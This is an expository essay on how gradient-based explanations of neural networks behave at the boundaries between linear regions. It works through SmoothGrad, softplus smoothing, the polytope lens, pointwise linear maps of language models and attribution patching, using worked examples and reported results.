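For the image classifier Inception v3, Smilkov and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation σ of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range worked well, and that averaging more than 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. They judged this by eye because there is no correct map to compare with. In a random sample of 200 pictures, the averaged maps were consistently more coherent than the plain ones.

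The credit network shows what the averaging does at a boundary. Each noisy copy of an applicant lands on one side of x₁ = 0.5 or the other, so it contributes a slope for x₁ of either 1 or −1. With many copies the average is

1 − 2Φ((x₁ − 0.5)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and gives the share of copies that land on the right.

| Noise σ | x₁ = 0.40 | x₁ = 0.49 | x₁ = 0.51 | x₁ = 0.60 |
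|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.68 | −0.68 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.68 |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.03 | −0.03 | −0.26 |

Near the boundary, the blend shifts almost in proportion to the distance from it. The slope for x₁ changes by at most 0.8/σ per unit of x₁, so with σ = 0.1 the two applicants at 0.49 and 0.51 get slopes that differ by 0.16 instead of 2. The slope for x₂ stays at 1 because it is 1 in both formulas.

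With only a few copies, the result is partly random. At x₁ = 0.49 and σ = 0.1, the true average is 0.08, but an average of 50 slopes of 1 or −1 has a standard error of 0.14, so SmoothGrad would return a negative slope about a quarter of the time. *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations* (Hill, McKee and colleagues, 2025) also criticizes the limited precision of sampling. Its method, SmoothDiff, breaks the expected derivatives into parts across the network and smooths only the nonlinear steps that make the gradient jump.

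### Replacing ReLU with softplus

Dombrowski and colleagues proposed a cheaper remedy, β-smoothing, which computes the explanation on a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU. They prove that for a single neuron, ReLU(w·x), this amounts to SmoothGrad with unlimited copies. If the noise in each feature has the density

p(ε) = β / (e^(βε/2) + e^(−βε/2))²,

then the average gradient of the neuron equals the gradient of softplus(w·x) with sharpness β/‖w‖.

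The slope of softplus at z is 1/(1 + e^(−βz)), which is also the probability that noise with this density is smaller than z. So the slope is the share of noisy copies in which the neuron is on. The density is close to a normal density with a standard deviation of about 1.74/β. In the credit network, β = 10 gives a slope of 0.050 at x₁ = 0.49, and SmoothGrad with the matching noise of 0.174 gives 0.046.

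The proof assumes that the noise along w has the same distribution as the noise in one feature. This is true only if the neuron depends on a single feature, because a weighted sum of the noise in several features is closer to a normal distribution. The spread is the same either way, so the error is small. The more serious limit is that the theorem covers only one neuron. For deep networks, Dombrowski and colleagues report only that the two methods produce visually similar maps.

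Both methods resist the manipulated images described earlier. Lowering β restored the original map of a manipulated image for all six explanation methods, and increasing the noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, so Dombrowski and colleagues ran 100 such attacks on each method. The two kinds of smoothed map were about equally hard to manipulate, and substantially harder than unsmoothed maps. But β-smoothing needs only one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy, and it typically uses 10 to 50 copies.

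They recommend a β of around 1, which changes the network a lot. When they prepared their attacks on DenseNet-121, they had to start from β = 30 because at smaller values the softplus maps no longer resembled the ReLU maps. At β = 1, a neuron whose sum is zero outputs 0.69 instead of 0, which shifts the sums in every later layer. The softplus copy may therefore give different predictions from the network it is supposed to explain.

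### An exact explanation of another function

SmoothGrad doesn't alter the network, but its map also belongs to a different function. The average of the gradients is the gradient of the average:

average of ∇f(x + ε) = ∇(average of f(x + ε)).

With unlimited copies, SmoothGrad therefore gives the exact gradient of a blurred version of f. In the credit network with σ = 0.1, blurring turns the sharp peak of 1.5 into a rounded one of 1.42. The slope of 0.08 at x₁ = 0.49 is correct for the blurred function, but in the original function a tiny increase in x₁ from that point raises the score at a rate of 1.

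*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025), by Mehrpanah, Gamba, Smith and Azizpour, tries to measure this cost. It defines the explanation gap between a function f and its smoothed substitute f̃ as

∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx.

The plain gradient has a gap of zero. For a single boundary, the gap is proportional to σ and to the square of the gradient jump. In the credit network over a unit square, the gap is about 0.009 for σ = 0.01 and 0.09 for σ = 0.1.

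The jagged function g shows why a large gap isn't always a loss. Averaging is a low-pass filter, removing rapid fluctuations and keeping slow ones, and g's sawtooth is extremely rapid. Away from the ends of the interval, noise with σ = 0.001 brings every slope to between 0.93 and 1.07. With σ = 0.01, the slope is almost exactly 1 and the gap is about 105, over a thousand times the credit network's gap with σ = 0.1. Yet the blurred function stays within about 0.005 of g, and its slope is the right one for steps of 0.1.

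### Measuring the gap through graininess

The gap is hard to compute for real methods, many of which never state which substitute function they explain. The 2025 paper therefore measures how grainy the maps are. Any map is a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. If S(ω) is the share of the map's power at frequency ω, the expected frequency is

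EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω,

and a grainier map has a higher EF. As a proxy for the gap, the paper uses the absolute difference in EF between a method's map and the plain gradient map.

According to a theorem about images, where neighboring pixels are similar, a network has grainier gradient maps when its output changes more sharply with its input. The proof relies on an idealized theory of networks, so Mehrpanah and colleagues also tested the prediction. They trained convolutional networks that differed only in the sharpness β of their softplus, on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two sizes of Imagenette, with ten repetitions for each dataset. On average, EF rose with β, and softplus approaches ReLU as β grows.

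The table gives their averages over 1,000 Imagenette pictures, multiplied by 10,000. One network used ReLU, and the other was trained from the start with softplus at β = 0.9. Grad-CAM builds its map from a late layer instead of the pixels.

| Method | ReLU network: EF | ReLU network: gap | Softplus network: EF | Softplus network: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
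| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

SmoothGrad made the ReLU network's maps 27 percent less grainy but had the largest gap in the table. This trade-off partly follows from how the proxy is defined. For any method that lowers EF, the reduction and the gap are the same number, so the two ReLU columns always add up to 0.390. The proxy also ignores where in the picture the detail lies, which the paper describes as an advantage, so a map that highlights the wrong side of a photograph could have a gap of zero. The small gap for integrated gradients shows only that its maps are about as grainy as the plain ones.

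The plain gradient of the softplus network is much less grainy than SmoothGrad's map of the ReLU network, and it is an exact gradient of the network in use. However, smoothing the network instead of the explanation can reduce the classifier's accuracy. Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training on Imagenette at 60 percent validation accuracy to compare the networks fairly. When they removed this cap and trained for about 200 passes through the data, the smoother networks reached lower accuracy than the sharper ones.

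The results also depend on the architecture. SmoothGrad lowered EF only from 0.263 to 0.247 on a pretrained ResNet-50, and from 0.222 to 0.221 on a vision transformer. In transformers trained from scratch, ReLU gave slightly less grainy maps than GELU, a smooth activation function, although the theory predicts the opposite. Batch normalization increased the fine detail considerably, while depth had little effect in these fairly shallow networks. Adding noise to the training images made almost no difference, but Smilkov and colleagues had found that it made maps cleaner.

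EF measures variation within one map, not differences between the maps of neighboring inputs. The theorem makes it plausible that the two occur together in trained image classifiers, but the experiments don't measure any jumps directly.

### Keeping part of the computation exact

Three newer methods also avoid relying on the raw gradient of one region, but each keeps something about the original network exact.

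The pathwise method of Lim and colleagues starts at the output, ranks the neurons in each layer by how much they favor the predicted class, and keeps only the routes through the top few. Each route's term is an exact part of the network's formula and stays the same when neurons outside the chosen set switch on or off. In their example, the gradient at (1, 4) is (−2, 0), and it changes to (−1, 1) when x₁ + x₂ falls below 4 and a first-layer neuron switches off. The chosen route doesn't pass through that neuron, so its explanation is (−1, 1) on both sides of the boundary.

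The selected terms no longer add up to the output. At (1, 4), the route's term and the network's constant sum to 4, but the output is 3. The selection also depends on the input, so the explanation can still jump when two neurons swap places in the ranking. In tests, the method has only a modest advantage once the comparison includes methods that average over a path. In the pixel tests described earlier, it scored 0.936 against 0.926 for integrated gradients when pixels were restored, and did slightly worse when they were deleted, 0.179 against 0.176.

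Another option is to soften only the backward pass that produces the explanation. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) does this by replacing each neuron's on/off factor of 1 or 0 with Φ(z/τ), where z is the neuron's sum and τ sets the amount of softening. Unlike β-smoothing, this leaves every activation, prediction and decision boundary unchanged. If the sums vary independently and normally around their current values, the softened factors also approximate the average gradient over nearby inputs. In the credit network, τ = 0.1 gives a slope of 0.08 at x₁ = 0.49, the same as SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1.

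Satkiewicz and colleagues tested the rule on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. On ResNet-50, it cut a measure of how much maps change under small disturbances from 0.952 for the plain gradient to 0.119, compared with 0.639 for SmoothGrad. It also cut infidelity, which measures how badly a map predicts the effect of altering the picture, from 83.3 to 6.0. Across three architectures and several ways of using the rule, 46 of 60 comparisons favored it, 7 went against it and 7 were inconclusive. In one of the unfavorable comparisons, the basic version was slightly less stable than the plain gradient on a transformer.

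Softening only the backward pass keeps the forward pass exact, but the map is still inexact. In a deep network, the softened pass combines the original activations with altered ReLU derivatives, and the result is generally not the gradient of any function. SmoothGrad's map, by contrast, is the gradient of a blurred version of the network, and the difference between that version and the original can be measured.

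Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, instead split a trained ReLU network into two networks, g and h, whose outputs differ by exactly the original output. Both are convex, so they can only bend upward, and neither decreases when a feature increases. The construction separates positive from negative weights and uses the identity

ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b.

For the credit network, up to constants, g is x₁ + x₂ and h is 2·ReLU(x₁ − 0.5). The gradient of g is (1, 1) everywhere, so an explanation based on g alone never jumps. But it omits the fact that heavy credit use lowers the score, because the whole gradient jump is in h. Subtracting h's gradient restores the exact explanation, including the jump. The split also isn't unique. Adding 5x₁ to both networks leaves the output unchanged but raises g's slope for x₁ from 1 to 6.

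In deep networks the gradients of g and h become very large, so Zimmermann and Loho subtract an offset controlled by α. At α = 0.5 the result is a multiple of the original gradient, and at α = 0 it is the true gradient of the split network. The table shows how one of their gradient maps for VGG16 changed with α. Pointing accuracy is how often the highest-scoring location lies on the object.

| α | Pointing accuracy | Change under small disturbances |
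|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.898 | 0.616 |
| 0.40 | 0.947 | 0.440 |
| 0.35 | 0.956 | 0.238 |
| 0 | 0.401 | 0.028 |

A moderate α improved both measures. At α = 0 the maps were by far the most stable, but they located objects less often than random maps, which scored 0.458. In the main comparison on VGG16, the best split-based map scored 0.938 for pointing, and the best existing method scored 0.887. On ResNet-18 the split-based map led by only 0.001, with 0.972 to 0.971. Many of these maps come from inner layers, so they don't explain the output directly in terms of pixels. Those layers were chosen using 50 validation pictures.

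### Does the smoothed slope answer a better question?

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives the usual defense of smoothing: where slopes fluctuate sharply over tiny distances, the slope at one point means less than the average around it. A standard identity for normal noise makes this more precise:

average of ∇f(x + ε) = (average of ε · f(x + ε)) / σ².

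The right-hand side gives the slopes that an ordinary linear regression would find if fitted to the network's outputs at the noisy copies. SmoothGrad therefore replaces a formula that is exact in one tiny region with the best linear approximation over a wider neighborhood. Real changes to a photograph or a loan application are not infinitesimal, so the approximation is often more useful, and for g it is clearly better.

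At the peak of the credit score, though, the smoothed slope can mislead. Moving x₁ by 0.3 in either direction from 0.49 lowers the score by about 0.3, but the smoothed slope there is only 0.08 because the slopes on the two sides nearly cancel. No single slope could describe both directions, and an applicant who sees 0.08 may wrongly conclude that credit use hardly matters.

The choice of σ can even change the sign of the slope. If the coefficient in the credit network were −4 instead of −2, the slope for x₁ at 0.49 would be +0.37 with σ = 0.01 and −0.84 with σ = 0.1. A bank could say that credit use counts for or against the applicant, and each statement would be correct for some value of σ. This is a case of the "no free lunch" theorem for explanations.

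Lim, Lee and Kim (2021), in *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, define a reliable explanation as one that identifies features that matter for both an input and the points near it. Their method, RelEx, learns a mask that preserves the predicted class across a batch of noisy copies of the input while keeping the mask's total weight small. They show that, under a quadratic approximation of the loss, a lighter mask holds over a larger neighborhood but describes the prediction less accurately. The user still has to choose how much noise to add.

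Smilkov and colleagues' noise range of 10 to 20 percent is weakly justified, because they chose it for the look of the maps and found that the best value differed from picture to picture. The noise is also large. With σ = 0.15, a typical noisy copy of a photograph with 150,000 color values is at a distance of about 58 from the original, several times as far as the alterations in Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments. The copies are speckled pictures far from the data manifold, where training hardly constrains the slopes. *AdaptGrad* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) points out that many noisy values fall outside the range that a pixel can have. It reports that this added noise makes up as much as 12.6 percent of SmoothGrad maps, and it adapts the sampling to reduce it.

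The choice of σ can only be justified by how the explanation will be used. If a credit bureau's records of credit use are typically off by 0.1, the smoothed function with σ = 0.1 in that feature is the average score over such errors, and its slope is worth reporting. If an applicant is considering a particular change, the bank can compute the score after that change and check whether the smoothed slope predicts it. The noise should also differ between features, since an error of 0.1 in a share of credit is unrelated to an error in income. If the intended use doesn't determine a single σ, reporting the slopes for several values would show whether the explanation depends on the choice.

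## Grouping regions to interpret image classifiers and language models

Smoothing blends the formulas of all nearby regions, whether or not they have anything in common. Another proposal, from mechanistic interpretability, keeps the regions and sorts them into groups that each have a meaning. Researchers in this field try to describe a network's internal computation instead of scoring the features of one input.

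Much of this field studies transformers, the networks behind language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, for each token (a word or part of a word), and every layer adds to those numbers. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers process each token's numbers separately. In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden (2025) recounts that Elhage and colleagues analyzed transformers as linear circuits in 2021, but only small ones without MLP layers. An attention layer becomes linear once its attention weights are held fixed, but the neurons in an MLP layer switch on and off, which changes the linear description.

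### One switch in one layer

A simple MLP layer computes W₂·ReLU(W₁x + b). Its output is a list of numbers, so its slopes form a matrix, the Jacobian, with one row for each output. Inside one region the Jacobian is W₂DW₁, where D holds the neurons' ones and zeros. When neuron i switches on, D gains a single 1 and the Jacobian changes by

vᵢuᵢᵀ,

where uᵢ contains the neuron's input weights and vᵢ its output weights. This is the general jump rule, except that both factors can now be read directly from the weights.

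When neuron i switches on or off, the layer's predicted response to a step of length 1 changes by at most ‖vᵢ‖·‖uᵢ‖, the product of the norms of the neuron's input and output weights. For a neuron with input weights (0.6, 0.8) and output weights (3, 4), this limit is 1 × 5 = 5. The change is 5 for a step along (0.6, 0.8) and zero for a step along (0.8, −0.6). An analyst can compute the limit for every neuron without running the model. If several neurons switch, the total change is at most the sum of their limits.

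This simple bound no longer holds when layers are stacked. The jump still has two factors, but both depend on which other neurons are on, so the same neuron can cause a large jump in one place and a tiny one in another. A bound based on the weights alone has to allow for the worst case in every other layer, so, like Dombrowski and colleagues' bound, it can become too large to be useful.

### Groups of regions as units of meaning

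In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) used regions to interpret networks because single neurons often respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, often have clearer meanings, but those meanings can change with the strength of the activations. When Black and colleagues scaled up a hidden layer's activations for a picture of a cougar, the classifier's prediction changed to cheetah.

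Their "polytope lens" divides the space of a hidden layer's activations into regions, using the on/off states of the neurons from that layer onward. There are too many regions to interpret one by one, so the researchers grouped them with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters of points and leaves out isolated ones. They clustered InceptionV1's activations at individual positions in images, and the language model GPT2-small's activations at individual tokens from a large collection of text. They also clustered the lists of on/off states alone, measuring distance by the number of states that differ.

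Most of the activation clusters seemed to have a single meaning. Among the GPT2-small clusters built from on/off states alone, one contained references to figures and tables, another decimal points, and another spans of time. The states were enough for this even though they omit how active each neuron is. But the evidence is a set of examples that the researchers interpreted themselves, and leaving out isolated points favors tidy clusters.

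Regions also compare less favorably with directions than the proposal suggests. Black and colleagues used a standard factorization method to extract 64 directions from one layer of GPT2-small and compared them with the clusters. Like the clusters, the directions mostly appeared to have single meanings, which suggests that some directions mean the same thing in all of the layer's regions. The experiments show that the clusters are more uniform in meaning than single neurons, but not that they are more uniform than well-chosen directions.

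### Whether boundaries gather where the meaning changes

Black and colleagues also predicted that InceptionV1 would have more boundaries between pictures of different classes than between pictures of the same class. For each pair of pictures, they counted the units whose on/off state differed and divided that count by the straight-line distance between the two activations. The resulting boundary density was lower for pairs from the same class, and the gap widened in layers closer to the output. An untrained network did not show this pattern.

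Black and colleagues describe the difference as "small, but significant". The p-value of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶ rules out chance but doesn't measure the size of the effect. Part of the effect could come from geometry. For neurons with random weights and no biases, the expected number of differing states is proportional to the angle between two activations, while the straight-line distance grows more slowly than the angle. Two activations of equal length that are 90 degrees apart would then have a density 6 percent higher than two that are 60 degrees apart, whatever they represent. The untrained network doesn't rule this out, because it hasn't learned to give pictures of the same class similar activations. Black and colleagues also followed curved paths between pictures, which largely avoid the problem. The density again tended to be higher where the predicted class was changing, but they call this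 trend relatively weak.

Their remaining prediction partly failed. They expected that when they scaled an activation up or down, the predicted class would change where boundaries were dense. The density peaked about halfway between the activation and zero, but many class changes happened at large scales, where there were few boundaries.

The predicted class can change within a single region. Scaling an activation by s within a region changes each class's score linearly. If the scores are 2s + 3 and 4s, the second overtakes the first at s = 1.5, although neither formula has changed. In Zhang and Wu's digit networks, a single region could contain points assigned to almost all ten digits.

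### Do nearby regions apply similar maps?

The grouping depends on the assumption that nearby regions transform their inputs in similar ways. Black and colleagues argue that neighboring regions differ in the state of only one neuron, so their maps should be similar unless some neurons have unusually large weights. The number of neurons whose states differ between two regions should then indicate, on average, how much their maps differ. They mention that one could check this by measuring the difference between the two matrices, but they report no such measurements.

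Zhang and Wu's comparisons of surrounding gradients support the assumption for typical neighbors in small digit classifiers. But the proviso about large weights matters a lot. Suppose that in a layer of 1,000 neurons, four neurons cause jumps of length 1 and the others cause jumps of length 0.01, all in unrelated directions. If two regions differ in 50 randomly chosen neurons, there is an 81 percent chance that none of the four is among them, in which case the regions' maps differ by about √50 × 0.01, or 0.07. If one of the four is among the 50, the maps differ by about 1, or 14 times as much.

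On average, the squared difference between a pair's maps grows with the number of differing neurons, which is consistent with the argument. But the difference can vary widely among pairs with the same count. In a one-layer network, weighting each differing neuron by ‖vᵢ‖·‖uᵢ‖ would correct for most of this variation. In a deeper network, the weights would have to come from gradients at the inputs being compared.

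### Smooth activations and gated units

GPT2-small uses GELU instead of ReLU. GELU multiplies a neuron's sum z by Φ(z), the cumulative normal distribution. Its slope is close to 0 for very negative z and close to 1 for large positive z, and changes gradually in between. Recording only whether z is positive therefore gives an approximate region with no sharp boundary.

Black and colleagues describe an extension of the theory that replaces the ones and zeros with probabilities. The map at an input is then an average of the maps of all the regions, weighted by how probable each region is. For a single layer with activation function g, the Jacobian changes between two inputs by

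Σᵢ (g′(zᵢ′) − g′(zᵢ))·vᵢuᵢᵀ,

where zᵢ and zᵢ′ are neuron i's sums at the two inputs. With ReLU, each bracket is −1, 0 or 1. With GELU it is usually a fraction, so the jump becomes a ramp. The bound based on norms almost survives, because the slope of GELU stays between −0.13 and 1.13, so no neuron can exceed its ReLU limit by more than 26 percent.

Many newer language models instead use gated units, which fit the account even less well. In Llama 3, each unit applies a smooth function called Swish to one weighted sum, p, and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum, q. When p is large and positive, Swish leaves it almost unchanged, so the unit computes roughly p·q. Its slopes are then roughly q with respect to p and p with respect to q, so they keep changing with the input however large p becomes. The slopes are nearly constant only when p is large and negative, where they are all close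 to zero. Attention and normalization also multiply quantities that depend on the input, and Black and colleagues leave open how to extend the polytope lens to attention.

### Stable zones in language models

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) describe a different kind of region in language models, defined by the model's output instead of its neurons' states. For two prompts, they recorded the residual stream at the last token after the first layer. They then ran the rest of the model from each of 50 points on the straight line between the two recordings and measured how far the final activations had moved.

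For dissimilar prompts, the output barely changed at first, jumped near the middle of the path and then barely changed again. For similar prompts, it changed at a steady rate. In tests on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models of the OLMo and Qwen2 families. The outputs of untrained models changed almost linearly. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

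Janiak and colleagues also compared these zones with activation regions. On paths that seemed to cross only one edge between stable zones, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B had different signs at the two ends. Most region boundaries thus don't correspond to a visible change in the model's behavior, and the number of flips is a poor measure of how much the behavior changes. However, they compared the gates only at the ends of each path. If most of the gates flip near the middle, boundary density would still mark where the behavior changes, as Black and colleagues predicted. Counting the flips step by step along each path would show whether this happens.

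An explanation can be unstable or uninformative even where the output is stable. Inside a stable zone, the slopes along the path are small, so a gradient explanation gives that direction little importance, even though a longer move in the same direction changes the prediction. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) measures this longer distance by rotating an activation toward a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and finding the smallest angle at which the later layers respond by more than a set threshold. Like the region margin, this angle is a distance to a boundary, but at this boundary the model's behavior changes noticeably.

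### A linear map for one prompt

Golden showed that a language model can be described exactly as linear at one prompt, even without strict regions. Golden writes each operation as an input-dependent matrix multiplied by the input. Swish, for example, multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1. Golden computes these factors for a prompt, along with the attention weights and normalization factors, holds them all fixed, and multiplies out the remaining linear steps. This gives one matrix per input token, whose outputs add up to the model's output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. The method works for versions of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 with up to 14 billion parameters.

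The matrices have few important directions, many of which correspond to relevant words. For a prompt about the bridge out of Marin, these words include ones for bridges and highways. This makes the method useful for exploring what a model computes. But the map is exact only at the prompt itself, unlike a ReLU network's local formula, which is exact throughout a region. Golden's earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), called the models locally linear, but the published paper calls them "pointwise linear".

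The difference already matters at the prompt. Freezing the factor in Swish preserves its value but not its slope:

| z | Swish(z) | Frozen factor | True slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 0.88 | 1.09 |
| −2 | −0.24 | 0.12 | −0.09 |

At z = −2, the frozen map implies that raising z would raise the output, but raising z would actually lower it. As in Armenta's example of a point on a boundary, an exact value at a single point doesn't guarantee the correct gradient.

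The map also depends on which parts are frozen. If a gated unit computes p·q with p = 2 and q = 5, freezing p gives the formula 2q and freezing q gives 5p. Both equal 10, but the first credits q with the entire output and the second credits p. Golden's near-perfect reconstruction confirms that the calculation is correct, but not that this division of credit is right.

Golden states that the map becomes "extremely different" a short distance away but doesn't measure the difference. The paper also argues that this matters less for language models because their inputs are words, which occupy isolated points in the input space. That argument is reasonable for explaining a fixed prompt, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what would happen if a word were replaced, or who alters the model's internal activations, which can take nearby values.

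Golden applied one prompt's map to others. In pilot tests, mixing the map for "The Golden Gate" into an intermediate layer made three models mention the Golden Gate Bridge while continuing unrelated sentences, including one about a trip to Arizona. The map evidently keeps some of the original prompt's meaning, which makes it useful for steering a model but is a reason not to use it to explain another prompt.

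### How well a map carries over to other prompts

Linear maps of single layers transfer best between inputs. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) computed ordinary Jacobians of each layer of Gemma-2-2B for 50 inputs and compared the output directions that each Jacobian amplifies most, scoring their similarity from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, the similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle layers. For prompts about the same concept, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers.

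Some similarity between layers' maps is automatic. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) notes that a layer adds its result to a copy of its input, so its Jacobian is the identity matrix plus a correction. Two such matrices can look alike even if their corrections are unrelated. The measure that Skifstad and colleagues use is less affected by this, because the identity amplifies all directions equally. But the measure ignores the input directions. Two maps that produce the same output pattern in response to completely different inputs would score 1, although explanations of what each map responds to would differ completely.

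The maps were still similar enough to be useful. Skifstad and colleagues computed one set of corrections from average activations and reused it on new prompts to steer the model away from toxic text. The share of toxic continuations from Gemma-2-2B fell from 4.16 to 0.18 percent. Their controller measures the current activation at each layer and adjusts the size of its intervention, so it can compensate for errors in the map, which an explanation could not do.

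The differences accumulate across many layers. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words using the Jacobian from an intermediate layer to the last layer, averaged over many contexts. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that this average need not resemble any of the individual Jacobians. In four open models, they plotted the strongest amplification factors of Jacobians from the middle layer to the last, and those of the average Jacobian differed visibly from those of the individual ones.

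Because the effects of x₁ cancel, the average of the credit network's two gradients is likewise (0, 1), which is not the gradient for any applicant. Ostrow and colleagues prove a general version of this for the lens. The average map's response to a direction equals the typical size of the individual responses, multiplied by their consistency across token positions and by their consistency across contexts. The lens therefore finds directions whose effects stay much the same across inputs, but misses even strong effects if they change direction with the context.

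Some tasks seem to depend mainly on such consistent effects. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) multiplied a word's activation in a middle layer by an average Jacobian to predict a related word. For relations between forms of a word, this worked nearly as well as a formula with an added constant. The paper tested only GPT-J and Llama-7b, and it didn't examine whether the models compute the related word this way.

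### When a gradient replaces an experiment

Researchers also use local slopes to find the parts of a language model that cause a behavior. Activation patching tests a component directly by replacing its activation with the value from another prompt and measuring how the output changes. Because a model has many components, researchers often use attribution patching instead. It estimates the change in output by multiplying the gradient by the change in the activation, which extends one input's local formula to another input.

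This can miss important components. *AtP* (2024) identifies two causes. Attention can be saturated, so its gradient poorly predicts the effect of larger changes, and positive and negative effects can nearly cancel.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced the error to the curvature of the whole network. For a change δ in the activation, the leading error is ½δᵀHδ, where H contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to that activation. The curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function is a poor estimate of this error. Across three model families, the whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's, and the correlation between them was only 0.04. Corrections based on the neuron's curvature had errors above 750 percent and were worse than no correction. The size of the effect depends on the rest of the network, as it does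 for gradient jumps in stacked layers.

Zhang and Wang instead compute δᵀHδ through the whole network, which takes one extra backward pass. For large changes, they divide δ into several steps and correct each one. With five steps, this reduced the error by up to 82 percent on Llama-3.1-8B. The correction depends on the smooth activation functions of these models. In a network built only from ReLU layers, H would be zero almost everywhere, so the correction would add nothing even if the patch crossed a boundary with a large jump.

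The errors can also be very uneven. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80 percent of the test error. These errors come from patching whole components rather than from jumps in single neurons, but they make it less plausible that every difference between two inputs matters about equally. The unevenness also makes the problem more manageable, because researchers who can identify those few components can test them with activation patching and use the gradient for the rest.

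## What one exact local formula reveals about the rest of the function

Attribution patching uses the slope at one input to predict the output at another. Whether this is justified depends on what else one knows about the function. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a definition. Roughly, an explanation is informative if it narrows down how the function could behave at other inputs.

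### Information as a smaller set of possible functions

Suppose a customer receives a model's output f(x₀) for an input x₀, followed by an explanation such as the gradient. The customer doesn't have the model but knows that f belongs to some class F, for example all linear functions. The output narrows the candidates for f to the functions in F with the same value at x₀, and the explanation narrows them further to those with the same explanation at x₀.

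If the explanation rules out at least one function, Günther and colleagues call it non-trivial. This is a low bar, because the functions it rules out may be a few oddities. To be informative, an explanation must also lower the Rademacher complexity of the remaining set, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. One draws n inputs from the data distribution, labels each +1 or −1 by a coin flip, and finds the function in the class whose outputs agree best with the labels:

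Rₙ(F) = average of the largest value of (1/n)·[σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ)] over f in F,

where σᵢ is the label of input xᵢ. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a class that can fit every labeling scores 1. A single function scores 0, because on average it agrees with random labels no more than it disagrees.

Suppose the possible functions are straight lines on the interval from 0 to 1 with slopes between −1 and 1, and the customer knows the output at x₀ = 0.5. For one random input x, the best line tilts as far as possible toward the label and gains |x − 0.5|. The average gain, 0.25, is the complexity. Once the customer also learns the gradient, which is the slope, only one line remains and the complexity falls to 0.

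An explanation can be non-trivial without reducing the complexity of the set of functions it permits. For example, a decision tree's output is constant except at its splits, so its gradient is zero at almost every input. Reporting a zero gradient at x₀ rules out only the trees with a split exactly at x₀. Moving such a split slightly gives a permitted tree that fits the random labels equally well, so the complexity stays the same.

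### Where a gradient helps and where it does not

The table lists the main results for gradient explanations.

| What the customer knows about the function | Is the gradient informative? |
|---|---|
| Linear, with bounded coefficients | Yes |
| Differentiable and within ε of such a linear function | No |
| Differentiable, with outputs between −1 and 1 | No |
| Differentiable, with a bounded gradient | No |
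| Differentiable, with a bounded gradient that changes at a bounded rate | Yes |
| A polynomial of any degree, with outputs between −1 and 1 | No |
| A polynomial of limited degree, with bounded coefficients | Yes |
| Linear in each cell of a known grid, with bounded coefficients | Yes |

The second row describes functions like the jagged g, if its corners are rounded.

The proof for all differentiable functions works by splicing. Suppose a function has the right output at x₀ and fits the random labels well, but has the wrong gradient at x₀. Some ball around x₀ contains none of the n random inputs. We can replace the function with f in the inner half of this ball and connect the two smoothly in the outer half. The new function has the right gradient at x₀ and the same values as before at all n inputs, so it fits the labels just as well. The same splice works at many inputs at once, so in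 this sense, knowing the gradients for a thousand customers would add nothing to knowing their outputs.

The splice fails if the gradient can't change quickly. Suppose the gradient at x₀ has length 1 and can change by at most L per unit of distance. A step of length t along the gradient must then raise the output by at least t − Lt²/2, which is positive for t below 2/L. Suppose also that all the random inputs fall in a narrow cone just beyond x₀ in the direction of the gradient, and all have the label −1. Every function with the reported gradient rises there, away from the labels. The mirror image of such a function, with the same output at x₀ and the opposite gradient, falls there and fits better. Such a sample is unlikely but possible, so requiring the reported gradient lowers the average fit.

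The theorem only requires the complexity to fall by some amount, however small. The distance over which the rise is guaranteed shrinks from 0.2 when L = 10 to 0.002 when L = 1,000. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know which values of L allow useful explanations.

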